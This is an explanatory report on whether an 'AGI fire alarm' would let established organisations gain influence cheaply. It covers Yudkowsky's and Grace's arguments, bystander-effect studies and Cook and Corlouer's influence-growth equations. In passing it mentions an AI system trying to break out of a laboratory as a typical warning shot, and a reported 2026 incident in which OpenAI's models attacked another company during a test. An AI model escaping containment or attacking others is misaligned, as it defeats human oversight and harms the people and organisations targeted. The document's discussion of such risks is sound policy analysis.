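# Fire alarms, trust and the price of influence in collective responses to risk

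## The claim about alarms and influence, and the terms it uses

In writing about artificial intelligence (AI) and other large-scale risks, a fire alarm is a signal after which everyone knows that everyone else takes a danger seriously. The metaphor goes back to a 2017 essay by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Much of the discussion since has been about whether such an alarm will ever sound for advanced AI. A narrower question is which organisations people turn to once an alarm has sounded, and whether those that already had influence easily gain more.

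The question matters in practice to philanthropic funders who want to lower the chance of a catastrophe from advanced AI. They can pay for research, such as technical work on keeping AI systems under control, pay for influence, such as contacts with AI companies or work on legislation, or keep their money to spend later. A funder who expects established organisations to gain influence cheaply in an emergency has a reason to help build such an organisation beforehand, and perhaps to keep some cash for the emergency itself.

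### The three parts of the claim

The claim joins three statements:

1. An alarm makes people look for organisations to defer to.
2. Organisations that already have influence then gain more of it at a lower price.
3. A funder should therefore change how much it spends before the alarm, and on what.

People in an emergency may well look for someone to follow and settle on a head of government, or on a scientist nobody had heard of a month earlier. The organisations that funders spent years building then gain no influence from that search for guidance. An established organisation may also gain influence for reasons that have little to do with deference, for example because a law already puts it in charge.

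Drawing a conclusion about spending from a claim about influence requires further assumptions. The funder must be able to move money in time, and the influence gained must be worth more than the research the same money would have bought. It is also not obvious whether the funder should spend earlier or later. The funder should buy influence early if influence already held multiplies when the alarm sounds, but waiting looks better if the alarm itself makes influence cheap.

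### Where the claim comes from

The source is a report by Cook and Corlouer (2022), *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, available on the website of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI system that can match people across most kinds of mental work. Cook and Corlouer imagine a single funder who wants the arrival of AGI to go well and must decide each year how much to spend on research and how much on influence. Most of the report describes a mathematical model of that decision and the resulting spending schedules.

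The claim about alarms appears in a few lines of the appendix, among the explanations of the model's many inputs. Cook and Corlouer expect that a party which already has some influence will find it "even cheaper" to get more during the alarm than before, because if there is panic, people will be "looking for trustworthy organisations to defer to" and to carry out a plan.

They offer this as a judgement, hedged with "it seems", and give no data or historical case for it. The estimates in the appendix are Cook's own, and Corlouer does not necessarily endorse them. Cook reports thinking about each for "at least five minutes", and sometimes no longer. The passage is therefore better read as a hypothesis than as a finding, and any argument about spending that relies on it needs evidence from elsewhere.

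The hypothesis extends reasoning that Cook and Corlouer apply to ordinary times. They suggest that an organisation with a good reputation can more easily persuade others to trust it and gets access to opportunities that are closed to outsiders. But they also think that the easy opportunities run out, and that an organisation visibly gathering power may start to look suspicious. On balance they judge that having influence makes it easier to gain more, and they expect panic to strengthen this effect.

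The same appendix also contains reasons for doubt. Panic may lead to poor coordination and wasted effort. AI companies on the verge of AGI may grow more averse to outside influence, since more people with bad intentions will be trying to exert it, and money may motivate people less if they believe that AGI is near. For such reasons, Cook and Corlouer expect extra spending on influence to bring smaller returns during the alarm than before it. This narrows the claim but doesn't contradict it. A well-known organisation could find that each additional grant achieves less than it did a year earlier and still gain influence far more cheaply than a newcomer can. The appendix passage supports an advantage for established organisations, but not a lower price of influence for everyone.

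### Two senses of "fire alarm"

Yudkowsky uses "alarm" to mean a public signal that makes it socially acceptable to act. When a school fire bell rings, every pupil hears it and knows that the others hear it too. The bell may be poor evidence of a fire, since most alarms are false, but on this account it works because pupils can walk out without the embarrassment of being the only one to leave.

In Cook and Corlouer's model, the alarm is instead a signal that gives the funder the exact time left until AGI arrives. Similarly, a shop assistant who learns in confidence that the shop will close on 1 March can plan around that date, while the rest of the staff carry on as before. By contrast, everyone may act on the school bell, but nobody learns from it when the flames will reach the stairs. The AISafety.info explainer *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* notes that later writers have sometimes dropped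 the social psychology from the term, and Cook and Corlouer do so in their 2022 model.

The distinction matters because the claim relies on both senses. A crowd needs a public signal that there is an emergency before it can look for organisations to defer to, while a funder needs to know roughly when the danger will arrive before it can safely spend its last dollar. The model doesn't guarantee that the signal and the date come together. To estimate how long the alarm would last, Cook and Corlouer imagine a leading AI company that has built AGI and is holding it back out of concern for safety, and they guess that a less careful competitor is half a year behind. Perhaps a few hundred people would know about such a situation. Some of them might badly want guidance, but there would be no public panic, and an organisation whose standing rested on public trust would have little to gain.

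The half-year in that example is an alarm phase, the period between the fire alarm and either the danger itself or the end of the emergency. For a coastal town, it is the two days between a hurricane warning and landfall. Even people who have heard the alarm will seldom know the date for certain. Cook and Corlouer allow for this by supposing that a funder would spend only some of its money during the phase, partly because it might suspect a false alarm.

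Grace (2021), writing for the research group AI Impacts, disputes the first sense of the term, and the objection is relevant to deference. People often ignore real fire alarms. In a filmed experiment that Grace describes, participants stayed where they were when the alarm went off and waited for someone to tell them what to do, though many grew nervous. They responded readily when a person in a vest told them to go. Grace suspects that alarms in schools and dormitories work partly through authority, because people take the bell as a sign that an institution has decided they are supposed to leave.

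This partly supports the claim, since frightened people did wait for instruction. But a vest shows only that someone holds a role, and the people in the room had no evident way to check whether the wearer had a record of good judgement. If that is typical, whoever visibly holds the relevant office will gain from an alarm, and years spent building a reputation may matter less than Cook and Corlouer suppose. A filmed demonstration with a handful of people cannot settle the point.

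### Alarms and warning shots

A warning shot is a limited harmful event that shows a larger danger to be possible. A small kitchen fire is one if it reveals that the wiring in the whole block is unsafe. A warning shot differs from a fire alarm mainly in that it consists of harm or misbehaviour rather than a change in what people know about one another. The AISafety.info explainer gives an AI system trying to break out of a laboratory as a typical warning shot. Its example of a fire alarm, which involves no damage, is an AI system winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad when people already agree that general human-level reasoning will follow soon after. The medal would not be a fire alarm without that prior agreement. AI systems passed earlier proposed thresholds, such as chess and Go, without triggering a fire alarm because none of those thresholds had been widely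 agreed on.

People sometimes use both terms loosely, for any event that raises concern, according to the *Warning shot* entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement. Journalists also use "warning shot". In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, Booth (2026) reports that many people applied it to a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models attacked another company during a test.

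The forum entry itself defines "warning shot" more strictly, as a global catastrophe that lowers existential risk (the risk to humanity's survival or long-term prospects) by making people more concerned about future catastrophes. Under that definition every warning shot succeeds, because an event that changed nobody's mind would not qualify. Studying whether harmful events lead to action requires a definition that leaves the answer open, so in this report a warning shot may or may not work as a fire alarm.

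There are good reasons to leave it open. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a theoretical paper on the race to build AGI, argues that developers would go on as before after a limited disaster unless it changed what they stood to gain or lose, for instance by prompting governments to impose liability. Given certain beliefs about their rivals, they would even speed up. The 2026 post *Warning shots for AI existential risk* reaches a similar conclusion. It lists conditions that an event must meet to bring about an effective response. Among other things, the event must be sudden, people must blame AI for it, and they must react with hostility to further AI development rather than enthusiasm for AI as a defence. According to the post, it is quite plausible that no event will meet all the conditions.

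One of its conditions comes close to the claim about influence. A workable policy must already exist, with "well positioned advocates" ready to press for it. This mechanism differs from deference, since officials might adopt a ready-made plan on its merits or because it is the only one available. The two mechanisms will be hard to tell apart afterwards, because organisations with good plans also tend to be trusted.

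Concern can also build up without any single event. Guest (2023), in *Risk Awareness Moments (Rams)*, proposes a term for the point after which concern about extreme AI risks is high enough to make drastic measures "possible, though not inevitable". A book or an AI system's failure could bring a particular audience to that point. Guest stresses that audiences differ: an agreement between AI companies might require only their leaders to be worried, whereas national regulation would require people in government to be. Deference also differs by audience, so ministers may come to defer to an organisation that the public has never heard of.

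### Influence, trust and price

Influence is how far an organisation can shape what the people handling the danger do. A family doctor has influence over what a patient eats, and a landlord over which boiler the tenants use. Cook and Corlouer define influence as control over the development of AGI, whether by "soft" means, such as personal connections, or "hard" ones, such as getting a law passed. They also count investing in AI companies to steer their decisions. Their model represents all of this with a single number.

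That simplification may do little harm in a calculation about budgets, but in the claim about alarms it hides the most important distinction, between trust in an organisation and its power. The doctor has trust but no power, since the patient can ignore the advice. The landlord may have the power to replace the boiler even if nobody trusts him. The sentence in the appendix is about trustworthy organisations, so the mechanism it describes depends on trust. If a central bank or a ministry gains new legal powers in an emergency, its influence has grown, but this supports the claim only if people's trust in the institution helped it gain them. A survey showing that trust in an institution rose is also incomplete evidence, because the institution may have had no more say over events than before.

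Deference links the two. It means acting on someone's judgement because of who they are, without checking their reasons, as when an airline passenger puts on a life jacket because a crew member says so. Someone who studies an organisation's argument and is convinced by it, or who obeys it for fear of a fine, has not deferred to it. Deference does not show that the organisation deserved it, because people in a hurry can see a reputation or a uniform but have to guess at the judgement behind it.

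The price of influence is the money spent per unit of influence gained. A plumber whom the whole street knows gets the next job through a neighbour's recommendation, while a newcomer has to pay for leaflets. Price is difficult to measure because influence can depend on earlier effort. The established plumber appears to pay nothing, but only because of years of reliable work. Similarly, an organisation that gains a lot of influence in a crisis week without spending a dollar may be benefiting from a decade of earlier spending, which a funder needs to count along with any spending that week.

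### Four questions for past emergencies

No emergency involving AGI has occurred, so the evidence has to come from other emergencies and smaller AI incidents. We can compare these cases by asking the same four questions about each.

1. Whom did people trust before the alarm? The answer has to rest on evidence from the time. An organisation that handled a crisis well tends to look, in retrospect, as though everyone had always relied on it.
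2. Whose influence grew during the alarm phase? The claim predicts that it was mainly the organisations that already had some. Gains by newcomers, or by bodies that people had distrusted, count against it.
3. What did that growth cost, or what did it depend on? Money, earlier preparation, legal authority, ownership and being on the spot are all possible answers, and a philanthropic funder can buy only some of them. Growth that depended on a statute says little about what a grant would achieve.
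4. How long did it last? Cook and Corlouer assume that influence does not fade during the alarm phase, though in their model it fades fairly quickly at other times. If trust gained in the first week of an emergency is gone by the third month, an organisation that needs half a year to carry out its plan will lose its hearing before it has finished.

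## The smoke-filled room experiment and the idea of a fire alarm

The fire alarm metaphor goes back to a 1968 experiment in which students in a room filling with smoke mostly did nothing about it when other people were present. Yudkowsky concluded that people need a signal that makes it acceptable to react to a danger, and argued that AGI will come without one. If he is right, the emergency in which established organisations would gain influence easily may never have a recognisable start.

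### The experiment

The social psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley began studying emergencies after the murder of Kitty Genovese in 1964. The media reported that 38 bystanders had watched for half an hour without helping her. Philpot, Liebst and colleagues (2019) note in *Would I Be Helped?*, a study of street violence, that later research casts doubt on that account.

Latané and Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a small room. According to a psychology textbook hosted by CNM, a community college in New Mexico, the experimenters released white smoke through a wall vent after a few minutes and watched through a one-way mirror as it filled the room. They wanted to know whether anyone would report the smoke, and how much that depended on who else was in the room.

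| Who was in the room | Who reported the smoke |
|---|---|
| One student alone | 75% of students |
| Three students, all real participants | At least one student in 3 of 8 groups (38%) |
| One student and two actors who ignored the smoke | 10% of students |

The figure for the three real participants counts groups rather than people, so it overstates how often individuals reported the smoke. If each participant had behaved like the students who sat alone, the chance of all three failing to report it would have been 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25, or less than 2%, so somebody should have reported it in more than 98% of the groups. Of the 24 students in this condition, only one reported the smoke in the first four minutes, and only three reported it at all. In the other five groups, the students stayed until they were coughing.

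People in groups were also slower to notice the smoke in the first place. Students on their own typically noticed it within five seconds, whereas the first person in a group took about 20. Latané and Darley put this down to manners, since people sitting with strangers avoid looking around the room.

In the original paper, which Grace quotes, the students who had stayed said afterwards that they had decided there was no fire. Many took the smoke for steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and several for artificial smog. Two students in different groups suspected a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly, and carried on with the questionnaire anyway. Almost all of those who stayed said they had paid little or no attention to how the others reacted.

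### Pluralistic ignorance

Psychologists call the usual explanation pluralistic ignorance. Everyone in a group privately has doubts, and everyone mistakes the others' outward calm for real confidence.

Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla see a wisp of smoke. Anna doesn't know what it is and would feel foolish running away from steam, so she hides her worry and glances at the other two to see what they make of it. Ben and Carla are doing the same. Anna sees two calm people and infers that they have judged the smoke to be harmless. This makes her a little less worried than she would have been alone, so she looks even calmer, which reassures Ben and Carla. All three end up reassured by one another, although none of them knew anything that the others didn't.

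Anna hides her worry, and she also draws a false conclusion from the faces around her. Yudkowsky stresses the embarrassment that leads people to hide their worry. According to Grace, Latané and Darley leaned towards the other explanation, that people fail to see something as dangerous when those around them are relaxed. The students' own accounts fit this explanation better, since they said they had ruled out a fire. But people may be unaware of such influences or unwilling to admit to them, and the same students denied being affected by the other people in the room, who plainly did affect them.

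Inaction has a different cause when people know there is an emergency but leave it to somebody else. In another experiment by Darley and Latané, participants heard what sounded like a person having a severe seizure in another room. Those who believed they were the only listener were much more likely to help, and on average they reacted in less than a third of the time taken by those who believed four others could hear it too. The listeners couldn't see one another, so they couldn't have mistaken other people's calm for a sign that nothing was wrong. EBSCO's *Bystander intervention and social psychology*, an encyclopedia article, lists this diffusion of responsibility as a separate cause of inaction, alongside social influence and inhibition in front of an audience.

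A loud bell could end pluralistic ignorance, because everyone would know that the others had heard it too. It would do much less to reduce diffusion of responsibility, because people who all know that something is wrong may still wait for someone to take charge. Cook and Corlouer expect people in this situation to look for an organisation to defer to.

### Yudkowsky's argument

In his 2017 essay, Yudkowsky uses the experiment to explain why a fire bell frees people to leave a building. The bell creates common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows about it, everyone knows that everyone else knows, and so on.

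Yudkowsky supports this by comparing the bell with smoke. Smoke coming from under a door is better evidence of a fire than a bell, and he could not recall ever leaving a building because of an alarm and finding a fire. If people hesitated over the smoke because they doubted that anything was burning, they should hesitate even longer over the bell. But he thinks they respond to the bell readily, so he concludes that they hesitate over the smoke because they worry about what the others will think, not because they doubt there is a fire.

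Yudkowsky expects no such signal for AGI, since every sign short of a working AGI will be open to dispute. He argues partly from history. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one. People who did not work with Fermi had even less chance of predicting it. Most observers, including most scientists in the field, judge how far off a breakthrough is by what they know themselves, but its date depends on what the best-informed group knows.

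He also thinks researchers confuse how hard their work feels with how long it will take. Their tools keep improving, and by his estimate a single graduate student in 2017 could do in a week anything the whole field could do with neural networks about five years earlier. But work at the frontier always feels hard to the people doing it, so they will never notice a change in difficulty that could serve as an alarm.

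Milestones are also unreliable because people cannot tell in advance which tasks require general intelligence and which have a shortcut. The impressive tasks that computers master first will tend to be those whose difficulty people most overestimated. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, observers learned something about progress in AI, but they also learned that chess was easier than they had thought. After the next milestone, anyone can again say that the task was easier than people had thought.

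Yudkowsky also does not believe that experts have a forecast that events could visibly depart from. He cites a survey of 352 AI researchers by Grace and others. Some respondents were asked when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and they gave a 50% chance of this happening within 121 years. Others were asked the same about every task, and they gave a 50% chance within 44 years. He also describes asking a panel of prominent researchers to name the least impressive feat that they were very confident AI would not achieve within two years. After a silence, two of them tentatively offered answers.

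Yudkowsky imagined that shortly before AGI, sceptics would point out that no AI was writing computer science papers or holding a sensible conversation. AI systems now do both, and people still disagree about how close AGI is, much as he predicted. This does not settle whether the incidents of 2026 amounted to an alarm.

His argument is about a public alarm, and it does not rule out the private kind in Cook and Corlouer's model. Fermi knew well enough what was coming three months before his reactor ran. People inside a leading AI company, or a funder they confide in, could have similar advance knowledge while everyone else was still arguing.

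Yudkowsky is also pessimistic about what would happen if a clear signal did come. He argues that institutions that have mishandled a problem in several ways at once do not become competent because of one more warning. And if everyone agreed that the danger was near and that some policy was the right response, that policy would probably have enough supporters already, so a funder who had waited for the agreement would be too late to add much.

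### Grace's reply

Grace accepts that people tend to act less on a risk when others are watching, but doubts that they need an alarm to overcome this. She thinks that when people escape dangers, even fires, it is seldom because of a single decisive signal. If so, the lack of such a signal for AI would be normal, and no reason to expect people to do nothing until the end.

Part of Grace's evidence is that literal alarms often fail. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment with an added alarm, a person who was alone jumped up to investigate, while people sitting with actors stayed where they were. The researchers did not write up the rerun, so it is little more than an anecdote. Grace also discusses a 1979 fire at a Woolworths store in Manchester that killed ten people, all of them in the restaurant. An evacuation expert she quotes says that diners could see the smoke and hear the alarms but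 thought they had time to finish their meals. Grace isn't sure how well this explains the deaths, because the victims seem to have headed for the fire escape in the end.

These failures are a particular problem for Yudkowsky's explanation, because common knowledge requires everyone to be certain how everyone else understands a fire alarm. Once people know that others sometimes ignore alarms, someone who hears one can no longer be certain that leaving will look sensible.

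Grace suggests that alarms work in more ordinary ways. They wake people who are asleep, make a noise that nobody wants to sit through and, in institutions, come with an order to leave. They also give cautious people an impersonal reason to act. Someone who thinks they smell smoke may seem fussy, but anyone can reasonably get up and check when a detector goes off. This last effect does not require a single dramatic event, since a survey of experts or a startling demonstration of an AI system can make it slightly easier to voice concern, even if only five people in a room have heard of it.

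Grace describes a process of escalation instead of an alarm. One person casually asks whether anyone else can smell something. If another sniffs and agrees, a third may get up to look, and the conversation grows more serious with each round until the group either acts or relaxes. She gives two examples from her own life. One night her boyfriend at the time asked whether she could smell smoke. She had already checked the house and found people on Twitter reporting the same smell, which turned out to come from a distant wildfire, so they took it no further. Another time, she was in a city square with colleagues when they heard a very loud bang. People joked about it, others joked back, and the group's concern faded, though she kept discreetly looking for information on her phone.

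Early movers matter a great deal in this account because each person who leaves the building makes it easier for others to follow. Someone who leaves has staked their reputation on there being a fire, which gives those who remain a little more reason to believe in it and a little less reason to be embarrassed about leaving. Grace thinks even one ally can make a big difference. She points to film of Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, in which a participant surrounded by people giving a wrong answer gives the right one once somebody else has done so.

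Her historical examples are risks that people came to take seriously without any alarm that she can identify:

- **Recombinant DNA.** A few scientists worried about certain experiments with spliced genes. Their concern spread until it led to the Asilomar conference, against opposition from other scientists that lasted to the end.
- **The ozone layer.** In 1976 the United States National Academy of Sciences concluded that the evidence for ozone depletion was strong, and several countries then banned the chemicals responsible. This is the closest thing to an alarm that Grace finds, but smaller groups had presumably been worried and investigating before the report.
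- **Climate change.** People have called many things an alarm, from Californian fires to the speeches of Greta Thunberg. Concern became standard on the political left without spreading to everyone.
- **Covid-19.** Average concern rose and fell in waves, individuals differed enormously, and people judged one another for too much caution as well as too little.
- **Nuclear weapons.** The bombing of Hiroshima gave the whole world a reason to take the danger seriously at the same moment. Yet Japan had not surrendered three days later, when the United States bombed Nagasaki, and it is unclear what "leaving the building" would have meant.
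- **AI.** In a survey that Grace helped to run, the median machine learning researcher put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at about 5%, though nothing like an alarm had occurred.

Grace offers these sketches tentatively, some of them after only a quick look at the history. They are also a biased sample, because a risk that everyone overlooked for want of an alarm would not come to mind as an example. They show that concern can grow without an alarm, but not that it grows fast enough, and Grace doesn't claim that it does. She writes that the process does not look "obviously up to the challenge", and suspects that people will agree to act on AI too late, a view close to Yudkowsky's.

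### Later tests of bystander behaviour

The smoke experiment was small, but hundreds of researchers have since studied the bystander effect, the tendency of individuals to help less when other people are present. Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011), in *The Bystander-Effect*, combined the studies published between the 1960s and 2010, which gave them 105 separate estimates from more than 7,700 participants. Overall, the presence of others lowered helping by about a third of a standard deviation (an effect size of −0.35). That is between small and medium by the usual conventions, and much weaker than the fall from 75% to 10% in the smoke experiment would suggest.

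The effect was weaker when people perceived danger, when the bystanders were real participants instead of actors told to do nothing, and when they knew one another. Fischer and colleagues argue that danger weakens the effect because people recognise a dangerous emergency faster and with less doubt. The Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP) adds that having others present can make it feel safer to step in.

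An experiment led by Fischer indicates the size of the difference. Participants saw a man become aggressive towards a woman. Some were alone, and others were with an actor who shrugged and said that he or she didn't want to get involved. The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports that when the man was small and thin, 50% of those who were alone went to help, compared with 6% of those with the actor. When he was large and looked dangerous, the figures were 44% and 40%. The article *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* cites the 2011 analysis as proof that the bystander effect does not hold in dangerous emergencies. But Fischer and colleagues themselves report that the effect is weaker in such situations and disappears or reverses only in some of them.

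Laboratory studies of this kind measure what an individual does, but a victim wants to know whether anyone will help. To find out, Philpot and colleagues examined recordings from street cameras in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. From 1,225 clips they selected 219 that showed a conflict between at least two people, with no police present at the start. Bystanders counted as intervening if they tried to calm the conflict, for example by gesturing, blocking an attacker, pulling someone away or comforting the victim.

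At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of the conflicts, and on average 3.76 did. The three cities did not differ significantly, although people regard central Cape Town as much less safe than the other two. Each additional bystander multiplied the odds that somebody would help by 1.10 (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.18). If that ratio held throughout, ten more bystanders would multiply the odds by about 2.6.

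These results are compatible with the bystander effect, which Philpot and colleagues did not test. On average, 16 bystanders were present and fewer than a quarter of them stepped in. Each person may well be less willing to help in a crowd, but a crowd also has more people who might help. The study is also limited by its footage, which comes from nightlife and business districts, where some bystanders had probably been drinking. The footage has no sound, so the researchers could not count anyone who only shouted or called the police.

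The later work narrows what we can conclude from the smoke-filled room. People in groups are not generally passive, but they hesitate most when they cannot tell whether there is an emergency and the people around them are strangers who show no reaction. A street fight is hard to misread, so bystanders rarely need an alarm. The risk from advanced AI is closer to the smoke, since it has no visible victim and experts disagree about how serious it is. These studies therefore fit Yudkowsky's concern about ambiguous signs better than any broad claim that crowds do nothing.

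The footage also fits Grace's account of early movers. In one clip that Philpot and colleagues describe, two bystanders walk towards an assault and others join them. A man then pulls the attacker away while a woman steps in between.

### What gradual concern does to the price of influence

Cook and Corlouer compare the price of influence before an alarm with the price during it. If concern builds in the way Grace describes, the price does not drop at a single moment. It may fall for one audience and stay the same for another. The heads of AI companies might be ready to listen to an organisation one year, and legislators only three years later, when competitors have arrived and the companies have lost interest. A funder who keeps a reserve for one large drop in price could miss several smaller opportunities while waiting.

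Gradual concern would still favour organisations that spoke up early. They took the embarrassment on themselves, and Grace observes that by the time someone is urging reluctant people to act, that person may already be "the leader of the going outside movement". Cook and Corlouer have a similar advantage in mind, but here it comes from having spent money and endured ridicule years earlier. It may be less valuable than it appears because, as Grace notes, concerns often become badges of political sides, as happened with climate change. An early mover may then have great trust on one side and none on the other, which would make it hard to coordinate a whole country.

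Influence may also come before the alarm instead of resulting from it. Grace points out that people find it hard to break away from a group even when fear isn't involved, and would feel awkward getting up from a questionnaire if hundred-dollar bills were falling past the window. A possible explanation, she says, is that leaving amounts to asking the others to follow, which they will do only if the person has enough standing. On this view, whether a warning becomes an alarm depends on who gives it. She suggests that Stephen Hawking calling AI a problem was more like a fire alarm than the victory of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, because somebody else had taken responsibility for the judgement. The National Academy's ozone report may have worked the same way. In such cases the trusted party already had influence when concern began to rise quickly, so not all of that influence should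 be counted as a gain from the alarm.

Grace recommends deciding in calm conditions who will have authority in an emergency. Her example is an employee at an AI company with the power to halt projects on safety grounds. This person would have influence as soon as an alarm was raised, whether or not anyone trusted them. How hard it would be to get this influence would depend on how willing the company was to create the post beforehand.

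None of the experiments shows whom people follow once they have stopped hesitating. The students in the smoke-filled room could only report the smoke or stay, with no leader to turn to and no rival advisers to choose between. The two actors had no reputation, yet they swayed the students by looking unconcerned. This is evidence that strangers can hold people back when a danger is unclear, but we learn little from it about who could get them to act. The street footage shows that several people often step in, but *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* points out that research on how they coordinate is scarce. Testing the claim about deference requires experiments that make people anxious and then let them choose whom to trust.

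## How influence already held lowers the price of more in Cook and Corlouer's model

How much an organisation could gain from deference in an emergency depends on how much the influence it already holds lowers the price of more. Cook and Corlouer represent this effect with a feedback exponent, alpha (α). If alpha is 0, the price of further influence is the same for an organisation with a long record as for a newcomer. If it is 1, an organisation with twice the influence faces half the price. They set it at 0.3, which gives the established organisation a moderately lower price.

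### The influence equation

The model treats influence as a stock that spending fills and time drains, like a leaking bath with the tap running:

yearly change in influence = spending^η × influence^α × competition factor − decay rate × influence

In the model, influence changes at the rate dI/dt = x^η · I^α · c − λI, where I is current influence and x is yearly spending on influence.

Each extra dollar buys less influence than the one before because of the spending exponent, eta (η). At the default of 0.2, an organisation that doubles its yearly spending gains 1.15 times as much influence, and one that spends ten times as much gains about 1.6 times as much. Cook and Corlouer choose a low value because ways of buying influence differ so much in cost. Employing one person to build a community of people concerned about AI costs roughly $100,000 a year, while investing in AI companies to steer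 them costs about $100 million. Their 90% range for eta is 0.1 to 0.5.

Influence^α is the feedback. At an alpha of 0.3, an organisation with twice the influence gains 1.23 times as much from the same spending.

The competition factor, c, reduces everyone's gains as more groups seek to influence AI developers. It also reflects growth in the number of developers that might build AGI, which makes a contact at any one of them matter less. Cook and Corlouer set the factor at 1 for 2015, when the funder Open Philanthropy made its first grants in the area. They put it at 0.9 for 2017 and 0.6 for 2022, and let it fall along an S-shaped curve towards a floor of 0.02, where influence costs fifty times what it did in 2015. The floor is very uncertain, with a 90% range from 0.001 to 0.1.

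The last term is decay, which covers losses of influence over time. For example, a funder may have friends at a company that then drops out of the race. At the default rate of 0.25 a year, half of any stock of influence disappears in about 2.8 years unless the funder replaces it. The 90% range for this rate corresponds to half-lives from less than three months to four and a half years.

If spending and competition stay constant and alpha is below 1, influence settles at the level where gains offset decay. Under the default values, a funder that permanently doubles its yearly spending raises that level by only about 22%.

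### What a unit of influence costs

The price of influence is yearly spending divided by the influence it buys, leaving decay aside:

price = x ÷ (x^η · I^α · c) = x^(1−η) ÷ (I^α · c)

For a given level of spending and competition, the price is therefore proportional to I^(−α). At an alpha of 0.3, doubling influence cuts the price by about 19% (2^(−0.3) ≈ 0.81), and a tenfold rise halves it. At an alpha of 1, doubling influence halves the price, and a tenfold rise cuts it by 90%. If established organisations gain influence very cheaply, alpha must be well above 0.3.

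Competition can easily outweigh a discount of this size. When the competition factor fell from 1 to 0.6, the price rose by two-thirds. At an alpha of 0.3, a funder would have needed about 5.5 times as much influence in 2022 as in 2015 to pay the same price. If the factor reached its floor of 0.02, the funder would need roughly 460,000 times as much, so no reputation could make up for it. Doubling yearly spending also raises the price, by 74%.

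The advantage looks bigger when we compare what two organisations must spend to make the same gain. Rearranging the equation makes the required spending proportional to I^(−α/η). With the default values the exponent is −0.3/0.2, or −1.5, so an organisation with twice the influence of another needs only about 35% as much money. If each dollar bought as much as the last, it would need 81% as much. The rest of the difference comes from diminishing returns, because the less influential organisation has to make up for its weaker position with extra dollars, each of which buys less than the one before.

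### Why alpha could be positive or negative

Of the forces that Cook and Corlouer describe for ordinary times, reputation and access raise alpha, while dwindling opportunities and suspicion lower it. The balance between them determines whether alpha is positive or negative. A minister's adviser who has given sound advice on one bill may see the next one in draft, at no extra cost to the adviser's employer. But an adviser whom every minister consults may attract newspaper articles about unelected advisers.

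Cook and Corlouer settle on a positive value, but their 90% range runs from −0.75 to 1. At the bottom of that range, doubling an organisation's influence raises the price of more by 68%. They are therefore not confident even about the sign, and a funder who shares their uncertainty should take seriously the possibility that early success makes later influence more expensive.

The suspicion they describe could matter especially in an emergency. Frightened people may want somebody to take charge, but they may also ask who stands to benefit. If both reactions grow stronger, alpha could rise or fall.

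### Growth during the alarm phase

For the alarm phase, Cook and Corlouer switch off decay and assume that the funder spends at a constant rate. They also hold the competition factor constant. Spending^η × competition factor is then a fixed number, k, and the equation shrinks to:

dI/dt = k · I^α

Dividing both sides by I^α and adding up the changes over an alarm phase of length T gives, for any alpha other than 1:

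I_end^(1−α) = I_start^(1−α) + (1−α) · k · T

Raising both sides to the power 1/(1−α) gives the final influence. Without feedback, the organisation would gain kT in influence.

The same line also shows how much a little extra influence held when the alarm sounds raises influence at the end. To keep the two sides equal, a small change in I_start must change I_end by (I_end/I_start)^α times as much. If an organisation's influence triples during the alarm phase and α is 0.3, an extra unit at the start adds about 1.4 units at the end.

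For a unit of influence held before the alarm to be worth two units at the end, influence must grow tenfold if alpha is 0.3, but only double if alpha is 1. Tenfold growth is a lot to expect in half a year, the default length of the alarm phase. The funder also has to keep the unit until the alarm sounds. At the default decay rate, a unit bought two years before the alarm has shrunk to about 0.61 by then, not counting any influence it helped to gain in the meantime.

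Suppose kT is 1, a newcomer starts with 1 unit of influence, and an established organisation starts with 4. Both spend the same amount.

| Alpha | Newcomer's gain | Established organisation's gain | Final value of an extra unit held beforehand (newcomer / established) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.75 | 0.78 | 0.34 | 0.65 / 0.94 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 1.13 | 1.60 | 1.26 / 1.11 |
| 0.6 | 1.32 | 2.71 | 1.66 / 1.36 |
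| 1 | 1.72 | 6.87 | 2.72 / 2.72 |

At the default alpha of 0.3, the established organisation gains about 40% more influence than the newcomer for the same money, a small advantage given that it started with four times as much. The newcomer rises from 25% of the established organisation's influence to 38%. At an alpha of 1, the newcomer stays at 25%, and the gap between them grows from 3 units to more than 8.

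The general solution fails when alpha is exactly 1, because it would require dividing by zero. Influence then grows exponentially, like money at compound interest, and I_end = I_start × e^(kT). Every organisation's influence grows by the same factor, whatever it started with.

When alpha is above 1, influence becomes infinite after a finite time, 1 ÷ [(α−1) · k · I_start^(α−1)]. At an alpha of 1.5, the established organisation's influence in the example would become infinite just as the alarm phase ended, when the newcomer would have 4 units. No organisation can have more than complete control over AGI, so the equation must stop being accurate well before then. A more realistic version would need to cap influence and slow its growth near the cap.

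The two organisations in the example also don't compete with each other, because the model has one funder and its competition factor doesn't change with what that funder gains. In a real emergency, a government that follows one organisation's plan may not use another's. Part of the established organisation's gain would then be the newcomer's loss, and the equation would understate the benefit of starting ahead.

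The length of the alarm phase affects kT far more than the budget does. If a funder spreads a budget B evenly over the phase, kT is proportional to B^η × T^(1−η). Cook and Corlouer set η to 0.1 for influence during the alarm, so doubling the budget raises kT by 7%, while doubling the time raises it by 87%.

### The mismatch between the claim and the numbers

Cook and Corlouer expect alpha for influence to be higher during the alarm phase than before it, which expresses the claim about panic and trustworthy organisations mathematically. But they set alpha to 0.3 for the alarm phase, the same value as before.

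| Input | Influence, before | Influence, alarm phase | Research, before | Research, alarm phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback exponent | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Spending exponent | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.05 |
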